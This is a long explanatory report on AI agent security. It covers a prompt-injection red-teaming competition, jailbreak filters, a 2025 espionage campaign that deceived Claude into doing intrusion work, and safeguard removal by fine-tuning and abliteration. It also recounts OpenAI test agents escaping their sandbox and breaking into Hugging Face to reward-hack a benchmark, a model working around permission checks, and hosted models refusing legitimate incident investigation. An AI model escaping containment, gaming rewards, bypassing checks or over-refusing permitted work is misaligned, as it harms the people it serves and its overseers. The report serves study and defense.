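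Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking email or fixing a bug. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider might control, such as a marketing email. In most scenarios, the participant had to get the agent to take a particular harmful action and conceal it in its reply to the user. In one, the goal was to make the agent mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would then see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

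CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results and Gemini in all 37. Models with higher scores on a difficult science test were only slightly harder to hijack, and the difference could have been due to chance. CAISI also mentions that it had separately found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

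The researchers ran a sample of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on a Qwen model succeeded against Opus. One template that presented the task as a simulation worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Weaknesses this widespread probably come from how developers train models to follow instructions, not from one company's mistake. Promises of rewards and threats of punishment, long used in jailbreaks, were among the most successful tactics, which supports Cisco's point about shared techniques.

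These percentages don't show how often criminals hijack real agents. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause, while a criminal would usually have to guess. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may help them resist attacks. Of the sampled attacks on the Chinese model Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it.

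The 13 models are also old. Gray Swan repeated the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, and has added a public bounty for attacks on agents as companies sell them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are versions of one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's most robust to that date on an outside prompt injection benchmark.

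### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A low success rate protects well against someone who tries once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares a success rate of 1 in 10,000 per attempt with the 1 in 200 that participants achieved against Opus 4.5.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 200 |
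|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th try. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% within eight tries and approached 100% long before the 200th. Some attacks probably kept failing for the same reason. Safeguards lowered the figure at 200 tries only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed all 200 times, so the setting can matter more than the model.

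An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. In Gray Swan's competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Account bans and monitoring limit how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose a developer closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, and each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The attacker then has about a 1% chance of success before losing the account, and would need 100 accounts to make 10,000 attempts. Payment and identity checks make those accounts harder to get. But once somebody finds a jailbreak that works reliably, others can copy it and succeed on the first try, so the developer also has to look for successful attacks.

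Account bans are less useful against prompt injection because the attacker may have no account with the developer. One hostile web page can reach thousands of agents belonging to different people, and the attacker can practice first on a private account or a downloaded model.

### Filters on requests and replies

Filters add protection that doesn't depend on the model's own refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Anthropic's filters, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version had one filter for requests and another for replies. Attackers got past them by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in terms that made sense only alongside the request. The new version therefore examines the reply together with the request.

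Running a large filter model on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, which uses much less. The probe is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the filter model, and the system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

Anthropic had people attack this system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. It took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got answers to all eight. These are the company's own results, and they cover only one group of dangers. Experts outside the paid testing program did find such methods for an earlier two-stage version, with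 substantial effort and automated tools.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the first generation of these filters. At 0.05%, a service with ten million daily requests would have 5,000 flagged each day. The figure includes correctly flagged requests, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower.

Other filters block far more harmless requests, at least on difficult tests. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested Llama Guard, a widely used filter model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted every harmless prompt that a filter blocked or the main model refused.

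| Safeguard | Harmless prompts tested | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1,805 from two collections | 1.83% |
| Guard model with 8 billion weights | 100 matched to harmful ones | 26% |
| The same guard model | 400 from a test of excessive caution | 35% |
| A standing instruction to be careful | The same 400 | 86% |

The main model refused 8% of the 100 matched prompts without any filter, so the guard model accounted for about 18 of the 26 percentage points. Llama Guard rejected only 2.2% of 1,000 prompts from the same test of excessive caution that produced the 35%. Figures from different set-ups therefore don't show which filter is better. The standing instruction blocks nothing itself, but it made the main model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered.

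Companies often combine several safeguards. ARI calculates that if each of five safeguards stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, only 0.001% of attacks get through. If all five miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a filter model were more independent of each other than those of two filter models, which is a reason to combine different kinds of safeguards. Adding safeguards also increases wrongful refusals. Five independent safeguards that each reject 2% of harmless requests would together reject almost 10%.

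### Fable 5 and the price of caution

Hacking and biology are especially hard to filter because attackers and legitimate professionals ask many of the same questions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened after the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for everyone.

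The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to a less capable model. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a disguised harmful request has to look very safe to get through. It calls this a safety margin and set a wider one for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

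Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the suspension did little to improve security. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check it by giving other models the same task. Anthropic has since proposed rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating regardless of the other three criteria. Developers and their critics would still have to agree on the facts, including whether a jailbreak occurred. When Pliny the Liberator published answers from Fable 5 on sensitive subjects, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that they did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

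Fable 5 initially blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained filter sends about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic also tried hiding a safeguard in Fable 5, which at first limited help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. The company told Fortune (2026) that this was the wrong tradeoff, and made the blocks visible. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Seeing each block helps an attacker who keeps trying, but honest users also need to know why the answer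 got worse.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

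Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software also divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes at several requests a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

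Deceiving Claude was a behavioral exploit, so the group did not need to enter Anthropic's servers or alter the model's weights. The same deception could have worked on an untampered copy. The break-ins that followed were infrastructure attacks on other organizations. Anthropic could ban the accounts and improve its filters, but the victims had to fix the vulnerabilities in their own networks and replace stolen passwords.

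Training Claude to refuse more often would also have hindered genuine security testers, who make the same claim and do much of the same work. In July 2026, refusals hindered people investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic now verifies the identity of security professionals who apply for fewer restrictions, using evidence from outside the conversation. Deception remains a problem, however. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

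The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it, because monitoring could reveal a pattern that was hard to see in any single request. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations. This account is Anthropic's own, and its report does not name the victims or present the evidence for the link to China. The group could also have used an open-weight model with its refusals trained away, in which case no developer would have been monitoring its use.

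### When prompt injection becomes a break-in

A planted instruction can make an agent do only what it is already able to do. If the agent can only write summaries, the attacker gets a false summary. If it can read private files and send email, the attacker can have the files sent out. If it can run commands, the attacker may get it to download and start a hostile program. The prompt injection has then led to an infrastructure attack, because the program gives the attacker unauthorized access to a machine and would remain there even if the model were replaced.

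Suppose a company's agent reads 2,000 hostile messages a year and obeys 0.5% of them, or ten. Training that cuts the rate to 0.05% would still leave one hijacking a year, which may be enough to leak the company's files. If the agent cannot send anything outside the company, no hijacking can leak the files, however the attacker words the message. The company has to block every outgoing route, including web links, because an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it opens.

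Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep outside material from steering their actions. For example, one model could read incoming email and fill in a fixed form, while a separate program that never sees the email decides which actions to allow. Cisco recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs, requiring approval for consequential actions and restricting network access. The travel agency could limit its refund tool to paying the original card no more than the fare. An outsider could still cause an unwanted refund but could not collect the money.

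Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce limits on what an agent can do. A sentence in the system prompt forbidding outside email is only text that the model reads, so it can't block an email. Even without an attacker, an agent may get around a weak control to finish its job. In fewer than 0.01% of the activity it monitored, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks or starting other agents with the checks turned off.

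Permission limits do little against a jailbreak when the harm lies in the answer itself, such as instructions for a weapon. They also can't prevent misuse of a permission the agent needs. An email assistant that sorts messages has to be able to mark them as read, so the attack on the contract deadline would stay within the assistant's limits. Asking the user to approve every such action would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. The company could instead have ordinary software list every message the assistant marked as read, so the user could find the missing deadline without relying on the assistant's summary.

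## Removing safeguards by further training

Even a model that resists every jailbreak can lose its refusals if someone changes its weights. A jailbreaker has to find wording that works, and may have to find new wording after the developer's next update. Someone who has trained the refusals out of a copy can use plain words to ask that copy for anything.

### Why refusals come off so easily

Training a model to refuse does not remove the knowledge of chemistry, programming and other subjects that it gained in pretraining. Rescorla says the original training costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while adapting a finished model is relatively cheap. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) notes that people who retrain a model for harmful purposes are often removing its refusals rather than teaching it anything new.

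The usual way to remove safeguards is to fine-tune a model on examples in which an assistant answers requests it should refuse. The model then starts answering other such requests too, so a few examples can be enough. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used 10 examples and less than $0.20 to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo follow almost any harmful instruction. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did the same to Meta's Llama 2 that year, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut the largest version's refusals to about 1% on two tests.

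In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a way to remove safeguards without any training examples of bad behavior. Across 13 chat models, refusal depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity. Editing the weights to suppress that pattern stopped most refusals and left most other behavior unchanged. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that this kind of edit, now called abliteration, takes a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor, and that free programs automate the work.

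### Retraining as a service and retraining at home

Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. In such a service, the customer uploads examples, the company trains a private version of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses that version through the company. The company can scan the examples, mix in some safety training, test the trained model, and close the account if it finds abuse.

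A determined customer can get past some of these checks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that hide a small share of harmful examples among ordinary ones, or disguise the harmful ones so that a scanner passes them. But the company still holds the retrained model and can monitor how the customer uses it.

The publisher of an open-weight model has none of these opportunities, because it does not see the training examples and usually never learns that the retraining took place. No scanner checks the examples when someone retrains a model on a private machine, so Hossain and colleagues used only harmful examples when they tested malicious retraining.

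### Tests on newer models

Hossain and colleagues tried nine methods on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, testing up to 40 settings for each combination of method and model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted only versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74, and those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defense reached 0.86 to 0.90.

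The condition about general knowledge matters because careless retraining can badly damage a model's capabilities. Training only to maximize harmful answers cut one Qwen model's accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded may agree to help with a weapon, but its help would probably be of little use.

In a smaller follow-up test, larger models were no more resistant to retraining. After retraining on 64 harmful examples, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

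These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers might since have learned to make refusals more durable. The programmer behind one abliteration method reported that older techniques increasingly fail on new releases. Young checked this in November 2026 by comparing five pairs of older and newer models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. He edited each model with several methods under the same limits, then tested it on 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing.

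The result depended on the model pair and the method. After editing with the older techniques, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below its predecessor's to 37 points above it. With the programmer's own method, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only one increase, in the OLMo family with the older techniques, was clearly larger than the variation Young would expect between runs. He also gave every method a fixed search budget, so an attacker who kept trying might remove more. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer model's safeguards are harder to remove.

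Removing refusals does not make a model more skilled. Young cites a study in which an edited model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The danger of a model without refusals therefore depends mainly on what the original could do.

Most people who want a model with its safeguards removed can download one instead of making it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Hugging Face removed one that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. The figure counts uploads, which can include many versions of the same model, and doesn't measure how people use them.

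### Training refusals to survive

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model's refusals survive further training. TAR simulates an attacker's retraining during the developer's own training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. SEAM links harmful and harmless learning so that retraining the model for harm would also damage its general abilities, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but is useless.

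Both methods assume the attacker will retrain the model. Kuo and colleagues instead used abliteration, which needs no retraining, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered on two standard tests.

| Safety training | First test, before edit | After edit | Second test, before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
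| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

The researchers made 96 different edits and counted a request as answered if any of the edited versions answered it, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. But choosing 10 edits in advance on a separate set of requests still gave about 85% of the full success rate on average. Kuo and colleagues then also trained for resistance to abliteration, which lowered the success rates by only 10% to 20%.

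TAR held up best here, but it can lower a model's general performance. The version its inventors published scored about 0.18 on the general test used by Hossain and colleagues, compared with 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Retraining still brought its score for harmful answers to within 0.12 of the undefended model's worst score.

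Some defenses work against a weak attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps, each one update to the weights, and made only 2% of the examples harmful. A defense called Booster, tuned for this attack, then cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense might help a company whose staff retrain a model on data containing a few harmful examples. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defenses in this comparison ended with a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher.

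Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining. In tests by outsiders, however, the best defenses lasted several hundred steps.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights from the start. The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from a team that included the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data of language models with 6.9 billion weights. This filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words) of text on the subject, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. It did not reduce the models' unrelated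 abilities.

The simplest way around filtering is to supply the missing material. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers may soon retrieve what was left out of its training data. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, since a model learns to find security holes largely by learning to program.

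Results were less encouraging in a study of protein models, which are much smaller than chatbots and learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predicting the structure of viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, especially for viruses that infect people, but left them about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

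Recovery cost more for larger models, and the attacker needed the right data, but $80 is a trivial obstacle for anyone with the skill to use such a model. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), still counts strict filtering among the most promising safeguards for open weights, because undoing it often takes much more computing than undoing later safety training. It also notes that some developers have used filtering to justify releasing weights. Given this result, those developers should show how much retraining their filtered models withstand.

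Filtering has a cost for honest users too. A vaccine researcher needs good predictions about exactly the viruses that the developer would remove.

### Testing for the worst case

A developer who expects people to remove a model's safeguards can remove them first and measure what the resulting model can do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed refusals and also trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, using biology tasks with web browsing for one and hacking contests for the other.

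The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's high-risk level in both fields. Compared with open-weight models already available, it added at most slightly to what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is a much better test for an open-weight model than counting refusals in the version the developer ships. But OpenAI could only measure what its own methods brought out at the time. Rescorla points out that attackers may later learn to strip the safeguards from models that people once considered safe. They may also connect an old model to better tools.

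Another drawback of comparing a new model with those already published is that the standard can rise with each release. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous published one, ten releases could raise the level of danger by 63%, though each increase would look small. A developer also needs a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's high-risk level.

OpenAI offered its method as guidance for other developers, but it is unclear how widely they have adopted it. In October, Meta announced its most recent release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta said the model had extra safety training because its weights would be public, showed strong safeguards and met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement includes no results for a version with its refusals trained away.

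Meta had earlier found that it could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk from its closed Muse Spark model without safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the same finding for a later closed model, but Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower once safeguards were in place and access was limited to its chat service. Muse Spark Open is a different version, and Meta may have better evidence about it. But for a model that anyone can retrain, the relevant result is the one without safeguards.

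### Why "weight tampering" is a misleading name

Researchers usually call safeguard removal "tampering", as in the name TamperBench. The word fits in that someone changes the weights, but it is misleading in a discussion of security, where it suggests an intruder interfering with something other people rely on. A person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model normally obtained it lawfully, knows what has changed, and deceives nobody who uses it. Meta even points developers to software for training Muse Spark Open further, though the model's license sets terms for commercial use.

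The defenses against weight tampering therefore don't stop users from removing safeguards by further training. Signature checks don't help because the user who would check the signature is the one who altered the weights, and two-person approval and locked-down servers protect only the developer's copy.

Removing a model's safeguards can become weight tampering when the model is passed on to someone else. If someone uploads the stripped model under the original's name, a school that installs it for its pupils has been misled, just as the hospital with the altered model was. This doesn't apply if the upload is labeled "uncensored".

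A company can also remove safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its customer service records could weaken the model's refusals without noticing. The remedy is to repeat the safety tests after retraining, which the bank has reason to do because it wants the refusals to work.

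### Whether to release the weights

No known training method reliably keeps a model's refusals in place when someone trains it further, so the policy debate is mostly about which models developers should publish and what everyone else should do about those already published.

Some argue that developers should not publish models above some level of dangerous ability, mainly because release is irreversible. Even Meta, which campaigns for open models, does not publish all of its own. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company publishes Muse Spark Open but keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed.

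Publishing a model's weights lets people run it privately, adapt it and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model in December after customers asked for that kind of control. Publishing weights also helps outside researchers, and Hossain, Kuo and Young could not have run their tests without them.

An American limit on open-weight models would deprive attackers of very little if it were set below the level of the Chinese models already published. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models so that American ones could compete better with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta has an obvious interest in this, but the competition is real. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open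 and closed*, estimated that without two new American models, Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

A limit set above the current open-weight models could still give defenders time, but how much is uncertain because the gap between open and closed models depends on the test. On one public coding test that Amazon reports, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Opus 60.1. A delay of some months is useful if software makers spend it fixing the security flaws that closed models find.

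Requiring worst-case tests is a compromise between banning releases and leaving the decision to developers. It would allow releases that add little danger and stop some that add a lot. Regulators would have to decide how much effort counts as a serious attempt and who checks it, since a developer that wants to publish has a reason not to try hard. They would also have to define which results count as failing, because otherwise the tests would not determine whether a model can be released.

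Rescorla thinks sophisticated users will get unrestricted models whatever developers do, so policy should focus on preventing the harm those models could be used to cause. That means fixing vulnerable software to prevent hacking, and in biology it could mean that companies making DNA to order check what customers ask for. Such measures also work against people who use no AI, or who use a model from a country with different rules. But they take time, and Rescorla thinks AI currently favors attackers over defenders in cybersecurity. Some victims, such as people whose faces appear in fake sexual images, also have few defenses they can strengthen.

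The last approach is unavoidable for models that are already public. It is a weaker reason to publish the next model, which may be more capable and could give attackers new abilities before the likely targets are ready.

### Defenders who need models without refusals

Some of the people who want refusals removed are defenders. Someone investigating a break-in may need a model to explain hostile code or reconstruct an attack, which a hosted model may refuse to do. A model with its refusals removed can do this on the investigator's own machine, without sending the evidence to an outside provider. The local model also can't become unavailable in the middle of an investigation, as Fable 5 did for its customers in June 2026.

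This is a good argument for giving defenders access to less restricted models, but it is less clear that they need weights that everyone can download. Defenders can get a less restricted hosted model through identity checks like Anthropic's, although the developer may reject some of them, and a team that isn't allowed to send its data outside can't use a hosted model. The study that Young cites found only a small gain on security tasks, which also suggests that removing refusals may not improve a defender's work much, at least where lack of skill was the main obstacle.

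Defenders do not all agree, either. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". His company sells protection against attackers who might use these models, but it also has to defend its customers against them.

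## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that turned out to be running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. This was an infrastructure attack, and nobody had jailbroken the models that carried it out. The hosted models that Hugging Face's staff tried first would not analyze the attack, so the staff needed one that would. Politicians have since cited the break-in in support of a bill in Congress and a lawsuit against OpenAI.

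### Two announcements, five days apart

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production infrastructure, the servers behind its live services. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents ran the attack from start to finish, moving through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords that Hugging Face's services use. By the time of the announcement, the company did not know whose agents they were, but it had closed the flaws that let them in, rebuilt the affected servers, started replacing credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

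On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn flaws in software into working attacks. The models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13. The company later corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) explains that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Most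 of the actions failed, but the agents could try so many that they still found a way through.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 26 that the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents used four accounts on other companies' services.

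Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. Dubach warns that the count of five is easy to misread because it covers only customers' content. The agents also read an internal database and a store of 136 keys.

OpenAI was slow to realize that it was involved. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led its security staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved. On July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had cut the agents off a week earlier.

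### Sorting the break-in

By the four sorting questions, the Hugging Face intrusion was clearly an infrastructure attack. The agents got in through flaws in Hugging Face's software and with credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They copied data, keys and code, and took control of servers. Replacing the servers and credentials removed the agents, and Hugging Face could do that itself. The classification would be the same if a criminal gang had done all this by hand.

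The questions are harder to apply to OpenAI's models. Nobody had secretly altered their weights, so this was not weight tampering. Nor was it a jailbreak, because OpenAI itself had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its filters to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI had asked the models to attack the test's targets, and they attacked Hugging Face as a shortcut.

Putting a clean copy of the research prototype on clean servers would probably not have removed this tendency, because OpenAI's training had encouraged it. Models sometimes earn a reward in training by cheating at a task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one exercise, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and got full credit. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during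 training runs that contributed to the prototype.

The same event was therefore an unintended failure at OpenAI and a hostile intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI had to change how it trained and contained its models, while Hugging Face had to fix the vulnerabilities regardless of the intruder's purpose, because a later intruder might seek something more damaging than test answers.

### "No tampering found" and "no ability to tamper"

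Companies worldwide run models downloaded from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered a popular one could do far more damage than one who read five datasets. Hugging Face reported on July 16 that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on its site. It also checked its own software supply chain and found it clean. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that the company's published packages and software images matched their expected hashes, which is good evidence that nobody altered them.

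The agents may still have been able to tamper with Hugging Face's code. On July 13, according to OpenAI, they used a stolen key to change one of the company's private source code repositories. They proposed the change as a draft, which set off the repository's automated checks. The draft was then closed without the change being added to the live software. noze's summary that Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to its code is therefore too broad. Dubach's wording, that no unauthorized change shipped, is consistent with both companies' accounts.

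The agents may also have been able to alter some users' models without controlling any of Hugging Face's servers. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the site. Someone with such a credential might be able to replace its owner's published files.

The lack of damage seems partly due to the agents having no use for it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, noticed that every destructive command the agent sent to a cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's controls also stopped some of what it tried, including 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys. But an intruder who wanted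 to plant a backdoor would have used the same access differently.

To show that the agents could not have altered public models, an investigator would need a complete list of the credentials they obtained or created, and of what each one allowed at the time. The list would have to include indirect access, because one credential can give access to a store of others. The investigator could then rebuild the system as it was in July and test whether any combination of those permissions could change the stored files of public models. Finding one route would prove that the agents could have altered them. The draft change has already shown that the agents could alter Hugging Face's source code.

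Checking whether anyone changed a model is easier. Hugging Face could compare the hash of every public file with a list made before July 9 and kept where the intruder could not edit it. Publishers could compare the files on the site with their own originals, and model signing would let users check for themselves. Log searches provide weaker evidence because the agents disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered.

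Outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face, but noze noted after the July timeline that no independent investigation had confirmed the company's findings. An independent investigation would be especially useful for establishing what the intruder was able to do, since Hugging Face has an obvious interest in reassuring the people who download from it.

### Hosted models refused to read the logs

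Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from the AI that sorts its security alerts. It also wanted to use AI for the investigation, because reconstructing so many actions by hand was impractical. Its staff first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and hostile code. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

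The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to do in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

At that point Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong. Making public models harder to jailbreak or keeping open-weight models off the market would not have affected OpenAI's test, and either step could have made the investigation harder.

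The episode exposes a weakness in refusals as a security measure. Refusals restrict whoever is using a particular model with its safeguards on, and in July that user was the victim of the intrusion.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its complaint on to the providers. It advised other companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves, and to do so before a break-in. That is sensible, although a small company may not have the hardware or staff to do it.

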